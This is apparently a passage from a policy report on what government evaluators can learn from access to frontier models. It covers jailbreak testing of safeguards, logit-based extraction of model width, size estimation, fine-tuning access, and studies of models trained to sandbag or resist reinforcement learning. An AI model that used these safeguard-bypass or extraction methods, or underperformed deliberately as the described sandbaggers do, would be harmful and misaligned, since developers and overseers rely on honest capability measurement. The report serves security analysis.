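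The developer also gains some of this knowledge, because it can log the evaluator's prompts and tool results when the test runs on the developer's servers. A rival institute with unusually good elicitation methods might therefore reveal more about elicitation than it learns.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave safeguard testers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for many forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't have to start again with each one. Developers invite government testers to look for both, and for ordinary software flaws in the products built around the model.

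On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described this work with CAISI and AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and how AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and CAISI later tested the released version. It found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, then showed that an attack using them succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

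OpenAI gave AISI much more, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off some protections on request and stopped its system from banning AISI's accounts. OpenAI notes that real attackers would have none of these advantages, which let AISI find failures that would be much harder for malicious users to discover.

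Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes. Before release, the institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and detailed rules on which requests to block. The testers could see the filters' scores, so they knew immediately whether a change had brought them closer to getting past the filters.

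| Tester and target | Weaknesses reported | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | 2 | Within one business day |
| AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen reports, May to August 2025 | Not published |
| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic's filters | "A range"; five examples, no total | Not published |

One day is the only exact repair time in either account, and it was for software flaws in one product. Weaknesses in a filter can take longer to fix because the developer may have to retrain it and then check that it doesn't block harmless requests. In response to AISI's reports, OpenAI made product changes, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its filters further. After one discovery, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to remove a whole class of weakness. It was still using a more recent discovery to improve them when it published its account.

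NIST (2025), CAISI's parent body, said both accounts describe concrete security improvements. But the companies chose which findings to publish, and the institutes benefit when their work looks successful. The accounts are good evidence that government testers find real flaws and that developers act on them, but they can't show how many flaws remained.

The material that helped the testers could be as useful to a rival state as the flaws they found. An evaluator that has read the exact rules and seen a monitor's reasoning on hundreds of requests knows what the system checks for. Some of this would also help a rival's developers build better safeguards for their own models, which the first developer's government might welcome.

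### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its best-known measurement compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

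The comparison shows that a determined developer can make a jailbreak much harder to find, but not that the whole industry has done so. It covers two unnamed systems in biology, one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found that jailbreaks in other subjects were often much easier to find, and that simple methods anyone could look up still worked on some very recent systems.

More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. AISI compared several models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. It found that differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the difference in resistance to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

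OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability, and some worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

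This may not mean that safeguards had become weaker since the 7-hour test. The subject was hacking, where harmful requests can look like a security engineer's ordinary work. By OpenAI's measurements, its monitoring caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples in a difficult test set and 80.6% of the hacking examples. While testing, AISI could also see the monitor's chain of thought and the filters' decisions, which a real attacker could not. A hostile state given the same access could probably assemble a team as skilled as AISI's, so AISI's times are a better guide to that threat than a novice's times would be.

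### How long knowledge of a weakness lasts

A weakness that an evaluator reports may no longer work by launch. Four private testing organisations began work on GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it had dealt with all their findings before the launch about five weeks later. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

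Skill in finding weaknesses lasts longer than knowledge of specific flaws. OpenAI prefers to work with the same outside testers on successive launches because they learn how its safeguards work and many of them improve their techniques over time. A government institute's staff would presumably learn in the same way. An evaluator that has tested three of a company's models could start on the fourth with a good idea of where to look, even if the company had fixed every flaw the evaluator reported.

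How well that skill works against later models depends on what the developer changes. If the developer blocks only the reported jailbreak, a variation may succeed, which seems to be why AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If the developer changes the design of its safeguards, as Anthropic did, some of the testers' knowledge becomes outdated. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also introduced filters that monitor the model's internal activations. It has to train these separately for each model because the activation patterns differ, so a weakness in one model's filter may not recur in the next model's.

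Several companies' models also share some weaknesses. For example, researchers developed the attacks mentioned earlier on an open model and then used them against GPT-4 and Claude 2. However, a rival needs no secret knowledge to attack a poorly defended system if public jailbreaks work on it. Knowledge from a pre-release test would be most valuable against the few well-defended systems, if their safeguards had similar designs. No published study measures how often weaknesses that government testers found in one company's safeguards also existed in another's.

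Open-weight models are an exception. The developer can't repair a copy that somebody has already downloaded, so a weakness can last as long as people use the model. But anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusal training and leave out the filters, so a secret jailbreak is almost useless.

### If an evaluator withholds a finding

These repairs all depend on the tester telling the developer what it found. AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. A rival state's institute might inform only its own government. It could also report a dozen weaknesses, earn the developer's trust, and keep the most useful one for its intelligence service.

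OpenAI and Anthropic describe no case of a tester leaving out a finding, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a developer may not know when it does. A developer would be most likely to notice if the tests ran on its own servers, where it could search the logs for successful attacks that the tester didn't report. It would have no logs to search if the tests ran on government machines.

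Those who consider the risk small can point out that the public starts looking for weaknesses as soon as a model is released. Anthropic says its public bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, bring in many varied reports. OpenAI planned to continue its automated search for universal jailbreaks after launching GPT-5.6. Any of these efforts could uncover the weakness the evaluator kept secret, and the developer would then fix it. A rival state could also have its own experts test the released model, and they might find the same weakness a few weeks later without the state having had an evaluator.

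This argument works better for weaknesses that are easy to find. Outsiders can't see the monitor's chain of thought or the filters' scores, so they may take much longer to find a flaw that AISI could find only with that information. They also risk losing their accounts, while an evaluator whose account is exempt from bans does not. By the end of its 2025 work with OpenAI, AISI was triggering so many warnings while developing a universal jailbreak that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. A withheld weakness is therefore likely to stay secret longer when the safeguards are better.

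Even so, a state with capable models of its own would need a jailbreak only for tasks those models can't do. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, and users can remove the safeguards from those models. A withheld jailbreak for a newly released model would give the state an advantage for some months at most, unless the same technique also worked on the next model.

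## What outputs reveal about a model's size and design

Developers of closed models often keep the design secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. An evaluator may be able to work out some of these details during a test.

Three numbers describe a model's overall design. Its width, or hidden dimension, is how many numbers it uses to represent the text at each step. Its depth is how many layers of calculation it applies one after another. Its size is its total number of weights, which grows with width and depth. Evaluators who have the weights can read all three directly, while others have to infer them from the model's outputs or learn them from documents.

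### Clues from plain queries

A model's speed and price are clues to its size, because a larger model usually needs more computation for each token, which takes time and costs the developer money. Epoch AI has used both to estimate the size of closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) says such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, because speed and price also depend on the chips, the software and how many requests the developer processes together. The estimates are probably even less reliable before release, when a model may have no public price and may run on different servers from the ones customers will use.

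Token counts show how a model divides text. If the same paragraph has a different token count than it did with the developer's last model, the developer has probably changed the vocabulary, which suggests a new training run. A tester can also find the context length, the longest input a model accepts, by sending longer and longer prompts until one fails. Customers can learn both facts on launch day, so an evaluator only learns them earlier.

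Factual questions give a better estimate of size. A model can work out the answer to a maths problem, but it can recall the year a small museum opened only if that fact is stored in its weights. Earlier research estimated that a model can store at most about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so the number of obscure facts it can recall sets a minimum for its size.

Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, tested 93 open models of known size on them, and fitted a line relating score to size. On that line, the estimated size doubles with each gain of about five percentage points. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size.

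For closed models, Li's estimates include about 4.7 trillion weights for GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4. The 90% interval for each runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Refusals can also distort the results. Li estimates about 1.3 trillion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, and attributes the difference to Opus 4.8 declining to answer far more often. An evaluator with a version that refuses less might get a more accurate estimate than the public can.

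*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) describes a similar method, which measures how accurately a model continues famous texts such as classic novels and scripture, and also gives only a minimum size. When applied to closed models, the method ranked each company's products by size and suggested that some developers were building much larger models with each generation while others kept model size within a strict limit.

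A model's mistakes can show whether it is an update of an earlier model or came from a new training run. Li counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both got wrong. Unrelated models almost never give the same false date, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they have the same weights. Each release from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 matched its predecessor less than 10% of the time, so OpenAI may have retrained the model for each release. Li calls these results suggestive because some comparisons involve fewer than ten shared mistakes.

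### How logits reveal the width

Logits can give the exact width. After reading a prompt, a language model holds the result as a hidden vector h, which is a list of d numbers, where d is the width. To score the possible next tokens, it multiplies h by a fixed matrix W that has one row for each token in its vocabulary:

ℓ = Wh

Here ℓ is the list of logits. A different prompt changes h but not W.

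Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2. It computes a token's logit by multiplying each number in the token's row by the matching number in h and adding the results. For the first prompt below, h is (1, 2), so the logit for "wind" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
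| rain | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| snow | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| wind | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| fog | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

The tester sees only the logits in the last three columns. The third of these is twice the first minus the second. For "sun", 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, and the same rule works for the other four tokens. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the first two logit columns, because every possible h is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1).

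The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the model's width. For a real model, the tester puts the logits from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the hidden vectors behind them, then

Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank equals d if W and H each have rank d. This requires a vocabulary of at least d tokens and at least d prompts that are different enough. Real vocabularies are easily large enough. The first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

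Computers round their numbers, so in practice a column is never an exact combination of the others. The tester calculates singular values, which measure how much the data varies in each independent direction. The first d are large and the rest are close to zero, so counting the values before the sharp drop gives the width, d.

Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits. The model converts logits to log-probabilities by subtracting the same amount from every logit in a column. If the tester then subtracts one token's log-probability from all the others in that column, that amount cancels, leaving the same differences the logits would give.

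With full logits, a tester can find a model's width, d, using only slightly more than d prompts. Carlini and colleagues needed just over 2,048 responses for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Even a width of 20,000 would take only about a tenth of the 205,000 exchanges estimated earlier for a large government test. But the tester must see the scores of more than d tokens. In a multiple-choice test, the developer could return scores for A, B, C and D alone, and the resulting four-row matrix would have a rank of at most 4, whatever the model's width.

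Full log-probabilities also carry information about the prompt. In the example, the logits for "sun" and "rain" together determine h, which is enough to calculate the other three. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this property to compress a model's output into d numbers without losing any information from the hidden vector. The aim of inversion is to reconstruct a prompt the user can't see, so an evaluator with this access might recover a system prompt the developer had withheld.

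### What researchers recovered in 2024

At the start of 2024, providers did not give customers full logits, but OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a fixed bias to the logit of any token. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that would normally rank first. They then subtracted the bias to find how far each token's original logit was from that of the normally top-ranked token. They repeated this for the whole vocabulary to recover all the relative logits for one prompt.

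They used the method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

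OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The group recovered the last layer, the matrix W, only for ada and babbage. They did not recover it for the other three models because they wanted to protect the weights.

Even for ada and babbage, the group recovered only W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix, not W itself. The logits alone are not enough to determine W exactly, because different versions of W and h can produce the same logits. In the five-token example, swapping the two columns of W and the two numbers in every h would leave all the logits unchanged.

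They did not recover any of the layers below and saw no obvious way to do so. The method also did not reveal the training data or how OpenAI had trained the models. They concluded that learning this one layer appeared to have no immediate practical consequences, though they thought it might help with other attacks.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of log-probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two, and that faulty responses had inflated the result. Carlini and colleagues knew the confirmed widths of two GPT-3.5 models but could not publish them, so outsiders had no official figure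 to check the guess against.

Inferring the model's size from its width was even less certain. Most models with a width of 4,096 had about 7 billion weights, so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. They added that its total size could be much larger if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

Their method can also detect changes to a model. If the logits change but still lie in the same d-dimensional space, the developer may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space itself changes, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. An evaluator that kept this kind of access after launch could check whether the model on sale was the one it had tested.

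### What still works on restricted interfaces

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the 2024 work. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a log-probability only for the token the model produces, and no longer let customers add a bias. The 2024 methods don't work under these restrictions. However, an evaluator with full logits can find the model's width more easily than customers could in early 2024, because it doesn't need to add a bias.

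Ellis and colleagues found a way to estimate a model's width through a restricted interface, but it takes an enormous number of queries. They send strange strings, such as emoji mixed with Braille, for which the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They send each string up to a million times and record the log-probability of whichever token appears. Eventually, many of the same tokens have appeared after nearly every string, and the log-probabilities of those tokens form a matrix whose rank they can estimate.

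In a test on 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12, but the worst errors were between 49% and 64%.

A typical model required about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. At roughly 40 tokens per request, that is 10 billion requests, more than 60 times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A developer would notice this long before the tester finished. Wider models generally need even more queries, and the group tested none wider than 4,096.

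Depth is much cheaper to estimate once the width is known. Ellis and colleagues time how long a model takes to begin answering prompts of different lengths. For long prompts, they use the approximation

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

In this formula, T is the time, L is the depth, d is the width and ℓ is the length of the prompt in tokens (above, it stood for the logits). The researchers find α and β by timing open models whose depth and width are public. Suppose an open model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and an unknown model has a width of 8,192. If the unknown model's time rises four times as steeply with ℓ², its depth should be 32 × 4 × 4,096 ÷ 8,192 = 64 layers.

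The timing method takes about 10 million tokens, which a government test could easily accommodate. Given the correct width, its estimates of depth and size were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion weights. An evaluator with access to full logits would know the width but might not know which chips the developer was using. One family of models needed a different β, and the group has not tried the method on a wide range of commercial systems. The US government helped fund the work, so it has some interest in what outputs reveal about design.

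Even when an interface returns only text, a tester can roughly estimate token probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token follows. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that up to 16 repetitions were enough to rank the probabilities of an open model's tokens fairly accurately. But 16 repetitions can't distinguish a token with a one-in-a-thousand chance from one with a one-in-a-million chance, so these estimates are far too crude for finding the model's width.

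*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that outputs can also reveal part of a model's design below the last layer. If the hidden vectors have passed through a narrow layer just before the end, they may vary in fewer independent ways than the rank suggests. Someone with enough logits could detect this narrow layer, which the 2024 method would miss, but they would still be far from recovering the whole model.

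### What width and size are worth to a competitor

Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. Competitors can already copy the width and depth of successful open-weight models, which have up to 1.6 trillion weights in Li's comparison. The difficult parts are collecting and filtering the training data, designing the reinforcement learning and keeping thousands of chips working together for months, and a model's width and size don't reveal how its developer did them.

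A model's size doesn't determine how much computation its training took. A developer could train a model with a trillion weights on 10 trillion tokens or on 50 trillion. Using 50 trillion would take about five times as much computation, but the two models would have the same width, depth and size.

A hint about size could still save a rival from an expensive mistake. Suppose a developer must choose between building a much larger model and training its current one for longer, and the wrong choice would waste $100 million. If the hint raised its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 60%, it would save $10 million on average. Li's estimates might influence such a decision. They put GPT-5.5 at about four times the size of GPT-5.4, so a rival might conclude that OpenAI had improved its model mainly by making it bigger.

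However, those estimates are so uncertain that the intervals for the two models overlap. A rival can also train several small models to compare its options before paying for a large one. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can ask it Li's questions, so the evaluator has only a head start unless the developer restricts or shelves the model.

A developer can also make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues describe adding extra directions to the last layer and filling them with random noise, too weak to noticeably affect the model's answers but strong enough to look real in the singular values. They made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. A developer could do this to a rival's evaluator with almost no effect on the test, whereas altering the answers to prevent distillation would ruin it. A cautious rival would therefore hesitate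 to base an expensive decision on a width inferred from logits.

### What documents reveal

An evaluator can learn things from a developer's documents that no analysis of logits can reveal. At the fullest level of disclosure in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, the evaluator learns which contractors supplied human-written training data and what rules the developer used to filter the data and remove duplicates. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could copy such methods.

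To take a hypothetical example, a document might explain that the developer generated ten solutions to every maths problem, kept those a program could verify, and dropped an earlier method because it made the model worse at writing. A rival's engineers could try the recipe the next day and would know to avoid the earlier method. They wouldn't learn about the recipe or the abandoned method from the model's width, and might never work them out from its answers.

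Hurel and colleagues' framework for RUSI makes a similar distinction. It uses "capability reconstruction" to mean learning enough about how a developer built a model to replicate it or make a similar one. It rates the contribution of different kinds of access to this risk:

| What the evaluator can see | Risk of capability reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Answers to queries, including logits | Low |
| Specifications of the computers that run the model | Low |
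| Evaluation data and results | Medium |
| The model's internals, read-only | Medium |
| Training data and methods | High |

RUSI's framework calls training methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques "the blueprint". It rates training information above even read access to the model's internals, because a finished model's weights don't show how the developer produced them. RUSI describes these ratings as indicative.

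RUSI's main example of capability reconstruction involves an employee rather than an evaluator. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, alleging that he stole information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. The case suggests that engineering documents are worth stealing, but RUSI says too little is public to tell whether anyone used them to replicate a model.

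Developers decide which documents to share, but they have less control over what a tester might infer from outputs. Evaluators have good reasons to ask for some of the information in those documents. Someone testing for biological risks may need to know how much dangerous material got past the data filters, to help judge what the model could have learned. The developer can give that figure without explaining how it made its synthetic maths problems. A request for the whole training recipe would be harder to justify as part of a safety test, and the recipe would be worth far more to a rival.

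## What fine-tuning access adds

With fine-tuning access, an evaluator uploads training examples through the developer's interface and tests the retrained model without seeing its weights. The developer trains a copy of the model on its own machines, so the evaluator can still compare the retrained model's scores with the original's. If nobody can write good answers to train on, the evaluator may be able to use reinforcement learning instead, by supplying tasks and a way to score the model's attempts.

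Evaluators want fine-tuning access because a model can fail a test it is able to pass. It may refuse, or it may have learned a poor approach that no prompt corrects. Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. A score after fine-tuning proves only that the model can do at least that well, since someone else might train it better. But if testers train a model hard and gain little, they have better grounds for thinking it is near its limit than if they had only tried prompts.

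Fine-tuning tests matter most for models that other people will also be able to retrain. In 2024 AISI listed opening a fine-tuning interface among the changes that could justify retesting a released model.

### Recovering hidden abilities

Researchers have tested fine-tuning on models they had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two small teams, organised by researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. The first team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did their best but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, meant to raise false alarms. The second team played the evaluators and had to find the sandbaggers.

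After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it got two right. The team was trying to separate deliberate failure from ordinary failure, which was difficult because training also raised the scores of some honest models, including one that gained 10 percentage points on a science test. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to make that distinction, so the team's low score is weak evidence against fine-tuning for that purpose.

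The two sandbagging models were Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, and Oak, which underperformed only on a hacking test. Fine-tuning worked very well for recovering their hidden abilities. One correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore full performance on that test.

| Training | Effect on Cedar | Effect on Oak |
|---|---|---|
| One example from the same test | Full ability restored | Hacking score up 35 points |
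| One example from a different test | Hacking score up 17 points | No gain in hacking |
| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain |

The second team did not see Oak's 35-point gain during the contest because it ran out of time to set up training for tasks that involve tools. A government institute with a week of access could easily have the same problem.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. On tic-tac-toe, one example raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opposing program always made the same moves and the models could win by repeating the demonstration. Oak gained 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 from the password, so the training seems to have done more than remove the sandbagging.

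*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had already reported that a few good demonstrations often recover a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), as further support. But they warn that a password-locked ability may be easier to recover than one a model conceals because of goals it acquired in training. Both of their sandbaggers were also versions of the same Llama model.

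Reinforcement learning is less reliable because it can only reinforce successes that occur. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that 64 attempts include a success is about 0.6%, so training usually has nothing to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models trained to avoid high-scoring behaviour resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, while still doing well on unrelated ones. A low score after reinforcement learning therefore does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

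### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to train one version to stop refusing requests, one to do well in biology using a web browser, and one to do well in hacking.

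Fine-tuning cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering the model's scores on general tests. It also made a large difference on some biology benchmarks. On a test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it trailed o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on further tests, found the fine-tuned model and o3 about equal on average.

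The training hardly improved the model's hacking. After practice on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, its gain on professional-level ones was small enough to be due to chance, and no version got through a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues suggest several reasons. The original model had not refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or misusing tools, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in its ordinary training.

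According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the trained versions did not reach its "High" risk level in either subject. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's ability, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds simple. The hacking result may not apply to the models of 2026, which can complete long attacks that gpt-oss could not.

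### What a rival could gain

Fine-tuning access would give a rival state's institute a better tool for its own work while the access lasted. The institute could, for example, train its copy on thousands of its government's translated documents to make a translator that knows the official terminology. It could also train the copy to refuse less. The gain in capability would depend on how thoroughly the developer had already trained the model in that subject, and the gpt-oss hacking results suggest that the gain can be small. The developer could also log every request the institute made, so the copy would be a poor choice for a secret operation.

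Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model as the riskiest kind of access overall among those they consider. They rate the risk as high for manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, real-world misuse, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate the risk of model theft as medium, and list no way in which this access would help a rival reconstruct how the developer built the model.

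These ratings cover everything from fine-tuning through an interface to rewriting the weights directly, so they probably overstate the risk of fine-tuning alone. The main danger of manipulation is that other people will use the altered model, which shouldn't happen if the developer keeps the evaluator's copy separate. The theft example, in which someone takes the weights with the safety training removed, would require the evaluator to break out of the interface.

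The institute would also learn how many examples the model needs to improve at a task, which kinds help, and when the gains stop. A large gain from a few examples suggests that the model already had most of the ability, while a small gain from many suggests that the developer had already trained it heavily on similar tasks or that the examples were poor. These findings would help a rival's engineers only modestly, since they can run the same experiments on open-weight models and inspect the results in far more detail. Fine-tuning wouldn't reveal the developer's training data or methods.

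Finally, the institute could measure how easily training removes the model's refusals. The result is useful mainly to someone who can retrain the same model, such as a thief with the weights or a customer who buys fine-tuning, and is of little use to an attacker who can only send prompts. If the institute's training data leaked, however, it could still help others misuse a model, as Charnock and colleagues note.

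When its access ends, the institute keeps its training data, the test scores and any answers it saved, but it has no copy of the original model or its fine-tuned version and can't run either. It could train an open-weight model on the same data, but that model might be less capable to begin with. If fine-tuning improved the saved answers, they might be better for distillation than the original model's answers. All this assumes that the developer actually closes the account.

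### What the evaluator reveals

Fine-tuning through an interface also exposes the evaluator, because the developer can read the training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a case in which an AI agent inspected the 1,000 examples used to fine-tune a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and noticed that all of them contained the same unusual instruction. The agent then queried the model and found harmful behaviour in about 31% of tests with that instruction, against less than 1% in the comparison. It concluded that somebody had trained the model to drop its safeguards when given that instruction. A developer could study an evaluator's training data in the same way.

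Training examples can reveal more of a government's secrets than test questions because they also contain the answers. If the institute used its own country's best model to write the answers, it would give a foreign competitor samples of that model's output.

The institute could upload only a few harmless examples, and the experiments above suggest that this would often be enough. In the 2024 study of password-locked models, training recovered hidden abilities even when the examples came from a restricted subject area, and training Cedar on a science question improved its hacking. But training Oak on an example from a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points without raising its hacking score. An institute that held back its secret material could therefore miss an ability that the model hides only on the subject of that material.

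Developers can also interfere with the test. A company that screens uploads for harmful content might reject the examples an evaluator needs. This is presumably why Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning in their list of grey-box methods.

### Helpful-only models as a substitute

A developer can avoid some of these problems by removing the refusals itself and giving the evaluator a helpful-only model, as OpenAI did for AISI in 2025. The evaluator then needs only black-box access. It doesn't have to upload examples of harmful answers, and it can't adapt the model to other purposes.

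The gpt-oss study suggests that a helpful-only model can replace much of what fine-tuning offers. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser, so an evaluator with a helpful-only model and a good browsing tool might have found most of the same risk. In their comparisons, they also used a helpful-only o3 to approximate what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. They didn't use a helpful-only version for hacking because the ordinary o3 refused only 0.7% of those tasks.

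A rival state, however, may find a helpful-only model more tempting than fine-tuning access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. If the developer is mainly worried about harmful answers, replacing fine-tuning access with a helpful-only model does little to reduce the risk. The replacement makes more sense if the developer is worried about what the evaluator might train the model to do.

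Testing a helpful-only model, which answers every question, can't show what further training would add. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A tester could discover that only by fine-tuning the models, because a helpful-only version would still lack the filtered knowledge.

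Removing refusals does not necessarily reveal a hidden ability. When Taylor and colleagues' second team trained the sandbagging models not to refuse, refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most tests got worse. Earlier researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues, had more success with this method, possibly because their training data was closer to the tests. Taylor and colleagues suggest that training against open refusals could accidentally teach a model to underperform in less obvious ways. A helpful-only model might then answer every question but deliberately answer some of them badly.

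An evaluator also has to trust that the developer hasn't tampered with the version it supplies, which is harder when their countries are political rivals. A developer that wanted to hide an ability from a foreign government could train the helpful-only model to fail selected tests, much as the first team did with Cedar and Oak. Fine-tuning access would give the evaluator a chance to uncover this. But the developer would still run the training on its own machines, and the evaluator could not directly confirm that the developer had trained the right model on the right data.

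## What weight-level access adds

An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can run the model for as long as it likes, instead of losing the ability to run it when fine-tuning access ends. But an evaluator can study the model's internals without a copy, either through the developer's interface or at a computer on the developer's premises.

| Arrangement | What testers can do | What they keep |
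|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Read and alter internal values, using commands the developer allows and can log | Saved results |
| Developer's premises | Work directly with the weights, under supervision | Notes and memories |
| A copy on the evaluator's machines | Anything their chips and skills allow | The model |

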